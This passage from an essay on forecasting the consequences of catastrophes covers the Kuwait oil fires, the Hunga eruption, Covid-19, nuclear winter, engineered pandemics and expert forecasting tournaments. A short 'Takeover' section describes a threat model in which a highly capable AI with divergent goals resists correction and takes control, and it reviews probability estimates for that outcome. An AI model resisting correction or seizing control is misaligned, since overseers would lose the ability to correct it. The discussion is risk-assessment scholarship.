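On 22 January 1991, when the first fires were burning, the astronomer Carl Sagan said on American television that their effects would be very similar to those of Tambora's eruption, which caused the "year without a summer" in 1816. According to Discover (1992), he expected crops to fail in South Asia and perhaps across much of the northern hemisphere.

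The Los Angeles Times' *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991) set out the reasoning a week later. Soot absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which rises and carries the soot higher, an effect called self-lofting. The smoke could spread over all of South Asia, and perhaps 20% to 40% of the northern hemisphere. One freezing night would destroy Asia's rice crop. Scientists also worried about the monsoon. Each summer the Tibetan plateau warms the air above it, which rises and draws in moist ocean air that brings rain. If smoke cooled the plateau by even a couple of degrees, the rains might fail.

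Others expected much smaller effects. In March 1991 Richard Small, an atmospheric scientist at a Californian research company, predicted that most of the smoke would rise only about three kilometres. Two more studies appeared in May. In *Environmental effects from burning oil wells in Kuwait*, Browning, Allam and Ballard (1991) predicted that daytime temperatures would fall by about 10 °C within 200 kilometres of the fires, but that the monsoon would probably stay within its normal range. In *Climate response to smoke from the burning oil wells in Kuwait*, Bakan (1991) calculated 4 °C of cooling around the Gulf and no weakening of the Indian monsoon.

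Some of the reassurance relied on a poor prediction of whether widespread sabotage would happen. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Nuclear Winter’ Fears Unfounded*, an expert argued that the wells were too spread out for Iraq to sabotage them all. The retreating Iraqi army damaged or destroyed 749 wells, storage tanks and refineries, and set 610 of them on fire.

From 16 May to 12 June 1991, two research aircraft measured the smoke from the Kuwait oil fires. Hobbs and Radke, in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, report severe effects nearby. The thickest smoke let through only about 10% of the sunlight, and Bahrain, about 400 kilometres away, had its coldest May in 35 years, about 4 °C below normal. But effects beyond the Gulf were probably small, and the monsoon did not fail.

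Hobbs and Radke give four reasons. The fires burned efficiently and produced about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, roughly a twentieth of some worst-case predictions. The smoke was less black than expected. It stayed below six kilometres, while the stratosphere above the region begins at about 13. The midday sun heated the smoke at a rate of about 25 °C a day, which made it rise, but not far. Finally, the particles stayed in the air for only a few days.

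Smoke from the 1991 Kuwait oil fires stayed in the air only briefly, partly because it contained salt. The wells brought up brine with the oil, and salt made up about 30% of the smoke's mass, compared with 15–20% for soot. The smoke particles attracted water, so clouds and rain could remove them. Scientists had assumed that oily smoke would repel water. A later study of satellite images, *Influence of the Kuwait oil fires plume (1991) on the microphysical development of clouds*, found that salt from the burning oil and brine affected clouds close to the fires.

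None of the forecasters had allowed for the salt, so the milder forecasts were correct but incomplete. They also had the advantage of coming later than Sagan's, which he gave on the day of the first fires. The studies published in May appeared three months after most of the fires began, and Browning's team used satellite observations of the smoke.

The January warning gave no probability, so it's hard to say how wrong it was. The newspaper article described the outcome as uncertain and argued only that the danger was likely enough to affect war plans. A forecast of a 10% chance of disaster is not proved wrong if no disaster happens, but Sagan had told viewers that crop failures seemed to be "in the cards". He later conceded in his book *The Demon-Haunted World* that Asia had been spared.

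Crews also put out the fires faster than expected. Some early estimates were as long as three years, but the crews improved their methods and extinguished the last fire on 6 November 1991, less than nine months after the army's retreat.

### Hunga, 2022

The underwater volcano Hunga, in Tonga, erupted on 15 January 2022. It put only about 0.4 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, but about 146 million tonnes of water vapour, which increased the amount of water vapour there by about 10%. Water vapour is a greenhouse gas, and no eruption on record had added so much of it at once.

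Jenkins, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Tonga eruption increases chance of temporary surface temperature anomaly above 1.5 °C*, estimated that the vapour would at first trap an extra 0.12 watts per square metre, and that this effect would fade over seven years. They also estimated a 57% chance that at least one year from 2022 to 2026 would be more than 1.5 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century, compared with 50% without the eruption.

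They left out the sulphur dioxide because the amount was about a fiftieth of Pinatubo's and they doubted that anyone could measure its cooling effect. They knew of a study that found net cooling in the first months, but thought this did not fit the effects of similar eruptions.

The sulphur mattered more than the water. Quaglia, Visioni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-model analysis of the impact of water vapor on the radiative forcing*, compared five climate models that simulated the Hunga eruption with water only, with sulphur dioxide only, and with both. The water alone had almost no effect on the Earth's energy balance. With both, the Earth lost an average of 0.19 ± 0.06 watts per square metre in 2022–23. The true loss may be larger, because newer measurements suggest that the eruption released about twice as much sulphur dioxide as the simulations included. The water did have an indirect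 effect. It helped the sulphate particles grow to a size that reflects sunlight well, which took a couple of weeks, compared with about four months after Pinatubo.

Zhu, Mann and colleagues' *The Hunga Volcanic Eruption Atmospheric Impacts Report* (2025) is a review of the evidence by 159 scientists from 21 countries. According to NOAA's *International Report Unveils the Global Atmospheric Impacts of the 2022 Hunga Volcano* (2025), the modeled surface cooling was about 0.05 °C, too little to distinguish from natural variation.

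The warming forecast had a skill score of about −0.5, which is worse than assuming no effect. The predicted gain averaged about 0.10 watts per square metre over the first two years, but later modelling gave an average loss of 0.19. The error was therefore 0.29, and the skill was 1 − 0.29/0.19. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured the energy balance at different heights. The error was also small in absolute terms, and nobody would have noticed either effect on the ground.

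A cruder method, scaling Pinatubo's 0.4 °C of cooling by the amount of sulphur dioxide released, would have got the direction right. Hunga released about 2.3% as much sulphur dioxide as Pinatubo, which gives about 0.01 °C of cooling.

The year 2024 was about 1.55 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century, making it the first to exceed 1.5 °C. Jenkins and colleagues had judged such a year more likely because of the eruption, but the 2025 assessment concluded that the eruption did not cause the record temperatures of 2023 and 2024. A forecaster who checked only whether the threshold was crossed would have counted the prediction as a success.

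Predictions about ozone had mixed results. Chemists expected the eruption to disturb ozone in the southern hemisphere, and it did in the following months. Some also expected it to enlarge the ozone hole that forms over Antarctica each spring, because extra water can produce more of the icy clouds that enable chlorine to destroy ozone. The hole opened early in 2023 and grew large, and Hunga seemed a likely cause, but the assessment found that the eruption's overall effect on the hole was minor. Ingo Wohltmann and colleagues calculated in 2024 that most of the extra water freezes and falls out in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, leaving about as much vapour as in other years.

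### Covid-19

For decades, public health experts had expected a pandemic. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a respiratory disease could spread quickly, kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. Covid-19 appeared within months. It killed at most about 20 million people, and the world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020.

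The British government's 2017 risk register greatly underestimated how many people a new disease could kill. It estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in the UK, and that a newly emerging infectious disease could kill up to 100. Covid-19, a new disease, killed more than 200,000, which is within the range for influenza but more than 2,000 times the upper figure for a new disease. The public Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

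Once the virus was spreading, epidemiologists estimated some of its biological properties quickly. On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London assumed that the virus killed about 0.9% of the people it infected, and calculated that it would infect 81% of the population if nobody changed their behaviour. For about 66 million people in Great Britain, this gives:

66 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 480,000 deaths

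The team's full model, which accounted for age, predicted 510,000 deaths. Nobody can check this number, because people stayed at home, the government imposed a lockdown a week later, and vaccines arrived within a year. The forecast was one reason for the lockdown.

Experts often misjudged the social consequences of the pandemic. In July 2020 the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility projected in its central scenario that unemployment would peak at about 12%. It peaked at just over 5%, largely because the government extended a scheme paying idle workers' wages that the office had assumed would end in October. Many people also feared a wave of suicides, but Jane Pirkis and colleagues examined 21 countries and found no significant rise in any of them in the first months of the pandemic.

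The Forecasting Collaborative, an international group led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, ran the largest test of such forecasts. In May 2020, 86 teams of social scientists received past data on American society and predicted monthly changes over a year in life satisfaction, the mood of social media posts, political polarisation, support for the two main parties, and bias about race and gender. Six months later, 120 teams made new or updated forecasts, bringing the total to 905.

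The Collaborative scored them by dividing each forecast's error by the typical monthly change in the past data:

scaled error = average error of the forecast / average monthly change in the past

If life satisfaction usually changes by 0.2 points from one month to the next and a team's forecasts are off by 0.3 points on average, the scaled error is 1.5. Scaled errors can be compared across quantities with different units.

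On average, the social scientists did no better than simple statistical methods, such as assuming that a quantity would stay at its past average or continue its past trend. They also did no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had studied the subject they were predicting, combined several disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data.

The tournament is weaker evidence about catastrophes than it may seem. Participants predicted how social attitudes would change during a pandemic, and many attitudes change slowly whatever happens, so a simple baseline is hard to beat. They were not asked to predict which governments would close schools or how many people would refuse a vaccine.

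The Global Health Security Index also seemed at first to be a poor predictor of Covid-19 deaths. In October 2019 it scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent and handle an outbreak. The United States came first, the United Kingdom second and New Zealand 35th. By the end of 2021 the United States had recorded about 2,500 Covid-19 deaths per million people, and New Zealand about 10. New Zealand's isolation helped, but its government also closed the borders early, and most people complied with strict rules.

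A 2022 study in The Lancet compared 177 countries and found that preparedness scores had no meaningful link with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. In 2023, however, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths, once they adjusted for age and uncounted deaths. Rich countries tend to have high scores, but they also have older populations and better records, which make their death tolls look worse. The United States still did much worse than its score implied. The index therefore contained some information about outcomes, but it measured things like laboratories and plans much better than whether leaders would use them and the public would cooperate.

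### How well the cases fit a pattern

These cases suggest that forecasters predict consequences well when an event is a larger or smaller version of a familiar one, badly when it involves something new, and worst when the outcome depends on how people react, though this pattern is only partly right.

| Prediction | What made it easy or hard | Result against a simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Pinatubo cools the planet | familiar kind of eruption | better |
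| Kuwait's smoke ruins Asia's summer | salty smoke, not foreseen | worse |
| Kuwait's smoke cools only the region | salty smoke, not foreseen | better |
| Hunga warms the planet | unusual amount of water | worse |
| Social trends in the pandemic | people's reactions | about the same |

One of the two forecasts about the Kuwait fires succeeded and the other failed, although neither anticipated the salt. An unexpected factor does not always make a forecast wrong. The salt made the smoke wash out sooner, which pushed the outcome further towards the mild forecasts. If the smoke had lasted longer than expected, the mild forecasts would have failed instead.

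Jenkins and colleagues studied the new ingredient in the Hunga eruption, water vapour, but mistakenly left out the familiar one, sulphate particles. The Pinatubo forecasters wrongly assumed that its particles would behave as El Chichón's had. A forecast based on a precedent can therefore be right overall but wrong in its details.

The table gives the weakest support to the claim that human reactions are the hardest to predict. The social scientists matched their baselines, while the warnings about Asia's summer and Hunga's warming did worse than their baselines, though these scores are for different kinds of question. The largest errors, such as the UK's estimate of 100 deaths, came from Covid-19, but that estimate was wrong about how a new disease would spread as well as how people would respond. People's reactions can also make the outcome better than expected, as they did with unemployment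 in Britain and the fires in Kuwait.

Four events are too few to establish a rule, and they are not a random sample. Three concern the atmosphere, which scientists can measure and model unusually well. All four are famous, and people remember striking successes and failures more than forecasts that were roughly right. The pattern was also derived from the outcomes of these cases, so the same cases cannot confirm it. Reclassifying a single forecast, for example by treating the Kuwait fires as larger ordinary fires, would change the result. The IMF test of damage functions used far more data, but covered only a small amount of warming.

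Most of these forecasters also knew much more than someone predicting the consequences of a future catastrophe would. Hansen's team knew roughly how much haze Pinatubo had produced, and Jenkins and colleagues had satellite measurements of Hunga's water vapour. Before an eruption, a forecaster would also have to guess those amounts. Even Covid-19, the deadliest of the four events, fell far short of a global catastrophe.

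## Risks with no precedent: nuclear winter, engineered pandemics and advanced AI

Geologists can count large eruptions in 100,000 years of deposits, and climate scientists have learned from the smaller eruption of Pinatubo. A nuclear winter, an engineered pandemic and a loss of control over advanced AI have never happened, so forecasters have no past cases to count and no observed effects to study.

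Some of the arithmetic from natural hazards still works. If something has not happened in n years, we can ask how high its yearly chance p could be and still leave a 5% chance of such a quiet record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, so at least two countries have had such weapons for 77 years without fighting a nuclear war. That record is too short to rule out a yearly chance as high as about 3.9%, which would make a nuclear war within a century 98% likely. The formula Baum uses, 1/(3n), gives 0.43% a year, or about 35% a century.

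A long record without an event limits its probability much more tightly. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites an estimate that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. But for nearly all of that time nobody had nuclear weapons, genetic engineering or AI. Both formulas also assume a constant rate, whereas the chance of a nuclear war changes with governments and the disputes between them.

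Knowledge of consequences carries over better, because much of it comes from physics and biology that hold whatever starts the chain.

### Nuclear winter

Nuclear explosions over cities would start large fires. Smoke that reached the stratosphere would, like volcanic sulphate, be above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that the smoke could stay up for years, spread around the globe and block sunlight. Scientists call the resulting cooling a nuclear winter.

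In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) simulated six nuclear wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and estimated the effects on major crops and wild-caught fish. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after a war between the United States and Russia. Measures such as wasting less food would make only a limited difference.

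According to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*, surface temperatures fell by 1 to 16 °C in these scenarios. If the least soot caused the least cooling and the most soot the most, 30 times the soot caused 16 times the cooling, so cooling grew roughly as the 0.8 power of the soot. In the Toba simulations, cooling grew only as about the fourth root of the sulphur, so 30 times the sulphur would cause only 2.3 times the cooling. An error in the amount of soot therefore changes a cooling forecast far more than the same proportional error in volcanic sulphur.

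The amount of soot depends on a chain of its own:

soot in the stratosphere = number of fires × area of each fire × fuel per square kilometre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share of the soot that rises high enough

Suppose we know the number of fires, but each of the other five quantities could be wrong by a factor of 2 either way. The product could then be wrong by a factor of about 4.7 if the errors are independent, or 32 if they all go in the same direction. Even for a war between India and Pakistan, Scientific American gives a range of 5 to 47 million tonnes, depending on how many warheads the two countries used and how many cities they destroyed.

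Scientists disagree most about how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated a nuclear explosion and the fire that followed, then put the smoke into a global climate model. They predicted less soot, less of it high up, and a milder outcome than earlier studies had. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) notes that they simulated the East Lake country club district of Atlanta. Houses around a golf course contain much less to burn per square kilometre than a dense city centre, so the result is weak evidence about an attack on the middle of Karachi or Moscow. It is better evidence that some nuclear fires would send little soot high up, which matters because the worst scenarios assume that many would send a lot.

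*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) shows that since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have stressed the uncertainty. The main figures on each side of the early debate were Carl Sagan, whose later prediction about the Kuwait fires proved wrong, and Edward Teller of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. If nuclear winter is real, even a successful first strike could starve the country that launched it, which weakens the case for maintaining the ability to launch one. Ross argues that the laboratories benefit from that ability.

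A group's stake in the answer is a reason to check its assumptions, but it doesn't show that the group is wrong. Ross accepts that neither side has been politically neutral. The more useful criticism is that the laboratories don't work with their civilian colleagues. The two sides could settle part of the dispute by simulating the same fire with the same fuel.

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review by the National Academies, which the US Congress requested in 2021. It covers everything from the choice of targets to the effects on society, except radioactive fallout. The committee saw classified work on the smoke that nuclear fires would produce, but it did no modelling and did not estimate the effects of any particular war. It found that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of warheads, more than the world now has. Some also assumed that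 countries would use their whole arsenals, whereas the committee thought about half was more likely. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, three with 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and one with a single detonation.

Ross reports that the studies the committee reviewed largely agreed that large amounts of smoke in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet substantially, but disagreed on whether that much smoke would get there. Forecasts of fire are poor because nobody has good maps of what would burn in modern cities, and old city fires may be a bad guide to how new building materials burn. The committee also lists how much smoke rain would remove as a major unknown. Forecasters misjudged this in Kuwait, where salt in the smoke helped clouds remove it.

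The committee found the greatest uncertainty near the beginning of the chain, in the fires and their emissions, and at the end, in how ecosystems and societies would respond. Its statement that overall uncertainty grows at every step may be too strong. By its own account, the loss of sunlight could level off once the smoke is thick enough, and beyond that point an error in the amount of smoke would matter less.

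To keep errors from accumulating, the committee recommended that research groups run the same scenarios and compare their results. Each group would pass a lower and an upper limit to the next, so that crop modellers, for example, could study how crops respond to a given cooling without first settling how much soot would rise. Many studies already start from a fixed amount of soot. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses simulations with 5 and 150 million tonnes, and *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, a study of what people could eat, uses 150 million and calls it only one possible outcome. Their forecasts are conditional on that much soot rising. The figure of 5 billion deaths from a nuclear war also depends on an assumed amount of soot, which scientists dispute more than any other step in the forecast.

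The climate effects of a nuclear war are still better known than its likelihood. Climate models agree that a large amount of soot would cool the planet, but the chance of war could be anything from almost nothing to a few per cent a year, and no measurement or experiment would narrow that range.

### Engineered pandemics

Past natural pandemics have varied widely in the harm they did. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. They also cite an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas after Europeans brought new diseases. Disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could wipe out humanity by itself, though one might contribute to extinction alongside other disasters.

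Evidence from past pandemics helps in forecasting some effects of an engineered disease. Travel would spread it along the same routes, and hospitals and governments would face much the same problems as they did with Covid-19. Once doctors had measured how easily it spread and how often it killed, epidemiologists could estimate the possible deaths within weeks, as they did in March 2020. Before an outbreak, they would have no such measurements. Past death tolls are not an upper limit either, because biotechnology might produce agents more dangerous than any in nature.

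Past pandemics are an even weaker guide to how often people would cause one. A natural pandemic starts when a disease spreads from animals or changes, while an engineered one would start with an accident or a decision. States ran large biological weapons programmes in the past, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make a weapon from anthrax. These cases show that some people would try, but they are not enough to estimate a steady rate of attempts, because better tools reduce the money and skill an attempt needs.

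In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 biosecurity experts and 22 skilled forecasters judged that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. The forecast of an epidemic therefore depended on a forecast of AI. Most of the experts had not expected one AI capability until 2030, but it had already arrived in early 2025.

Estimates of the chance of the worst outcome differ enormously. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which people never recover, at 1 in 30 over a century. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie consider extinction from an engineered agent extremely unlikely but do not rule it out. In the forecasting tournament described below, the typical skilled forecaster put the chance of such an extinction by 2100 at 0.01%,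 about 330 times lower than Ord's figure. Ord's category is broader and his period longer, but those differences are unlikely to account for such a large gap.

Scientists can sometimes foresee the harm an organism would do before anyone has made it. In 2024 leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. They argued from basic biology that immune systems would probably fail to stop such bacteria. If other researchers follow their advice, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

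### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

With so little data, forecasters often have to rely on judgement. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test how far careful argument could bring people's judgements together. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons or disease, or "superforecasters", people who had predicted short-term events unusually well in earlier contests.

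The tournament had four stages, as Rose Hadshar explains in a summary written with the institute. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in online groups, initially with people of their own type and later with the other type as well. Respondents typically spent dozens of hours on it, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would be answered by 2024 and 2030. Prizes for accurate forecasts about 2100 would come too late to matter, so it also rewarded people for writing persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say.

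Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts the organisers' hope that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups towards the same answers, but the groups did not converge. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the median forecasts for all causes together, and a reader's comment on the announcement adds the figures for nuclear war.

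| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The institute describes the two groups as most similar on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, since their forecasts of extinction from nuclear war differed by only about half a point, but the ratio between those forecasts was larger than for extinction from all causes.

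Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to kill everyone. The result is 30% for the experts and 11% for the superforecasters, a ratio of 2.7. The groups therefore disagreed about as much over whether a catastrophe would happen as over whether it would kill everyone. The calculation is rough because a ratio of two medians need not match any one person's view. Catastrophe is also defined here as the death of a tenth of humanity, so its forecast probability already combines the chance of an event with its effects.

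Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. People who weighed evidence impartially should have moved closer together, but Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially when nobody would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

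There are simpler explanations too. Participants who commented on the announcement said that written discussion was slow and that reading other people's hasty notes took a lot of effort. One reader commented that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another comment quotes the report's finding that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meeting. Many people in that movement worry about human extinction, so the experts who took part may have been more worried than experts in general.

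The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when it asked for a percentage. A researcher at the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but nobody had measured it.

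### Scoring the forecasts, including those about AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants, like the social scientists who made forecasts during the pandemic, failed to beat simple rules, in this case assuming no change or extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a good deal, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

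The largest surprise was AI. Participants had given probabilities for how well AI systems would do on several standard tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students.

| What happened by mid-2025 | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
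| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' estimates would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' at about 1 in 500. But all four depended on how fast AI was improving, so one mistake about its speed could explain every miss. Together they count as little more than one miss, just as 20 regions of the same country gave economists little more information than one.

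Participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Forecasting errors about new technology went in both directions, so adjusting every forecast upwards would not have corrected them all.

Accuracy on these short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with views about the risks by 2100. The superforecasters' good record elsewhere is therefore not a strong reason to prefer their 1% estimate of extinction to the experts' 6%, and the experts' better forecasts of AI progress are not a strong reason to prefer theirs.

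Estimates of when AI will match people have changed quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews these estimates. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, broadly means AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 2060. In a survey a year later, it was 2047. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI, defined less strictly, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

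The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every job, and the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than for every task. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two answers should have been close. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the time businesses need to adopt a technology, but they also list the gap as an effect of wording. Wording is the better explanation, because both questions asked what machines could do and told researchers to ignore adoption.

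In a 2025 survey, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81% or higher, and another quarter at 30% or lower. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems.

Forecasters badly misjudged when AI capabilities would arrive, which weakens the claim that events are easier to predict than their consequences. But a test score or a proof is easy to check, so they could see their mistakes, and many revised their dates within a few years. Forecasts of what AI will do to society have been corrected far less.

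### From what AI can do to what it changes

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people widely use it, and when it measurably changes the economy or society. An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. After American factories adopted electricity, industry-wide productivity gains took another two to four decades. AI could spread faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and very capable systems might help businesses adopt them.

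The date when AGI's main economic effects begin is its arrival date plus any delay before the economy changes. If AGI arrives between 2033 and 2047, the two medians above, and the delay is between zero and 40 years, those effects could begin at any time between 2033 and 2087. Of that 54-year range, 14 years come from uncertainty about when AGI arrives and 40 from uncertainty about how quickly the economy changes. Someone who thinks electricity is a poor comparison and allows at most ten years for the delay would attribute most of the uncertainty to when AGI arrives.

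Even the effects of AI that people already use are hard to measure. In a 2025 trial by METR, which tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Economists found hardly any effect of AI on the Danish labour market up to early 2024.

Recent studies of young people's jobs give mixed results. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics (November 2026), in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring in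 Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause, such as a weaker economy. Both findings could be right, since the countries differ and a drop in hiring takes time to show up in employment. But experts still disagree about how AI has already affected jobs, and forecasts of what much stronger AI will do start from that disagreement.

Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of the signals that people use to judge AI's future. They rate the growth in computing power and the general shift in forecasts towards earlier dates as highly robust. They give their lowest rating both to forecasts of a specific date for AGI and to forecasts of its economic impact. By that measure, AGI's economic impact is no harder to predict than its date, and neither can be predicted well.

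### Takeover

An AI takeover would mean that AI systems gained control over human affairs and people could not take it back. The most discussed route is that companies build a system much more capable than people, with goals that differ from theirs, and it resists attempts to correct it. A takeover is a consequence of building such a system, so its probability combines two questions:

P(takeover by 2100) = P(such AI by 2100) × P(takeover | such AI)

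ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. But many leading researchers consider such an outcome very unlikely.

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all of them experts, put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The estimates differ by a factor of about 167.

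The worried group's overall estimate of 20% implies at least a 20% chance of catastrophe if very capable AI arrives, and a higher chance if they aren't certain that it will. If the sceptics agreed about that chance, their overall estimate of 0.12% would imply that very capable AI had at most a 0.6% chance of arriving this century (0.12% divided by 20%). Hardly any forecaster is that doubtful, and the median AI researcher expected very capable AI by 2047. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what very capable AI would do.

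The tournament also found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run questions between the participants most and least worried about AI, according to a passage that one reader quoted from its report. They expected much the same progress over the next few years but disagreed about where it would lead. AI is therefore the clearest of the three cases in which people disagree more about consequences than about occurrence, although forecasters were wrong about occurrence too.

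The date when advanced AI arrives matters much more in forecasts over a short period. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to *'Sock puppets'* in Forbes Australia (November 2026). His forecast depends on very capable AI arriving by 2029 and being likely to take over. Someone who agreed with him about the danger but expected such AI in 2047 would call the three-year risk low, so the two would seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is when they disagree only about when it will arrive.

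## Deciding what to do when consequences cannot be predicted

Governments and companies have to prepare for disasters even when forecasters disagree about what the disasters would do. Several methods let them leave out part of the usual calculation, such as the probability of the event or the exact size of the loss. Each method has a weakness because of what it leaves out.

### Conditional forecasts

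Conditional forecasts can show whether people disagree about whether an event, such as an AI takeover, will happen or about what would follow it. A government can also use them to compare policies before anyone has settled when the event will happen.

Conditional forecasts also help when a forecast changes what people do. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that a warning of disaster may lead people to prevent it, while a reassuring forecast may lead them to neglect it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town's chance of a serious flood in the next decade is 30% without a dike and 5% with one. The council will build the dike only if the published forecast is above 20%. A forecast of 30% would lead the council to build the dike, lowering the chance to 5%, while a forecast of 5% would lead it to do nothing, leaving the chance at 30%. Any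 single number would therefore be wrong, but a forecast of 30% without the dike and 5% with it is right whatever the council does.

A reader of the essay replied that an accurate single forecast usually exists if people react gradually. For example, suppose the true chance falls steadily as the published forecast rises:

true chance = 40% × (1 − published chance)

The published forecast and the true chance are equal at 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. A forecaster who ignored the reaction would publish 40%, and the true chance would then be 24%. But to find the 29%, the forecaster must know how strongly people will react, which is often hard to predict. A conditional forecast does not require knowing how strongly people will react.

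The main weakness of conditional forecasts is that nobody can score them if the condition never occurs. For example, the prediction of 510,000 British deaths from Covid-19 if people did not change their behaviour could not be scored, because people did change it. If a forecaster makes 100 conditional forecasts and each condition has a 2% chance of occurring, only about two of them can be scored, which is far too few to check calibration.

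People can also misread a conditional forecast as a statement about cause and effect. Countries that impose lockdowns may have more deaths than countries that do not, because governments impose lockdowns when an outbreak is severe. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict more deaths if there is a lockdown, even though the lockdown would save lives. To help a government choose, the forecaster must predict how the same outbreak would unfold with and without a lockdown.

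### Storylines

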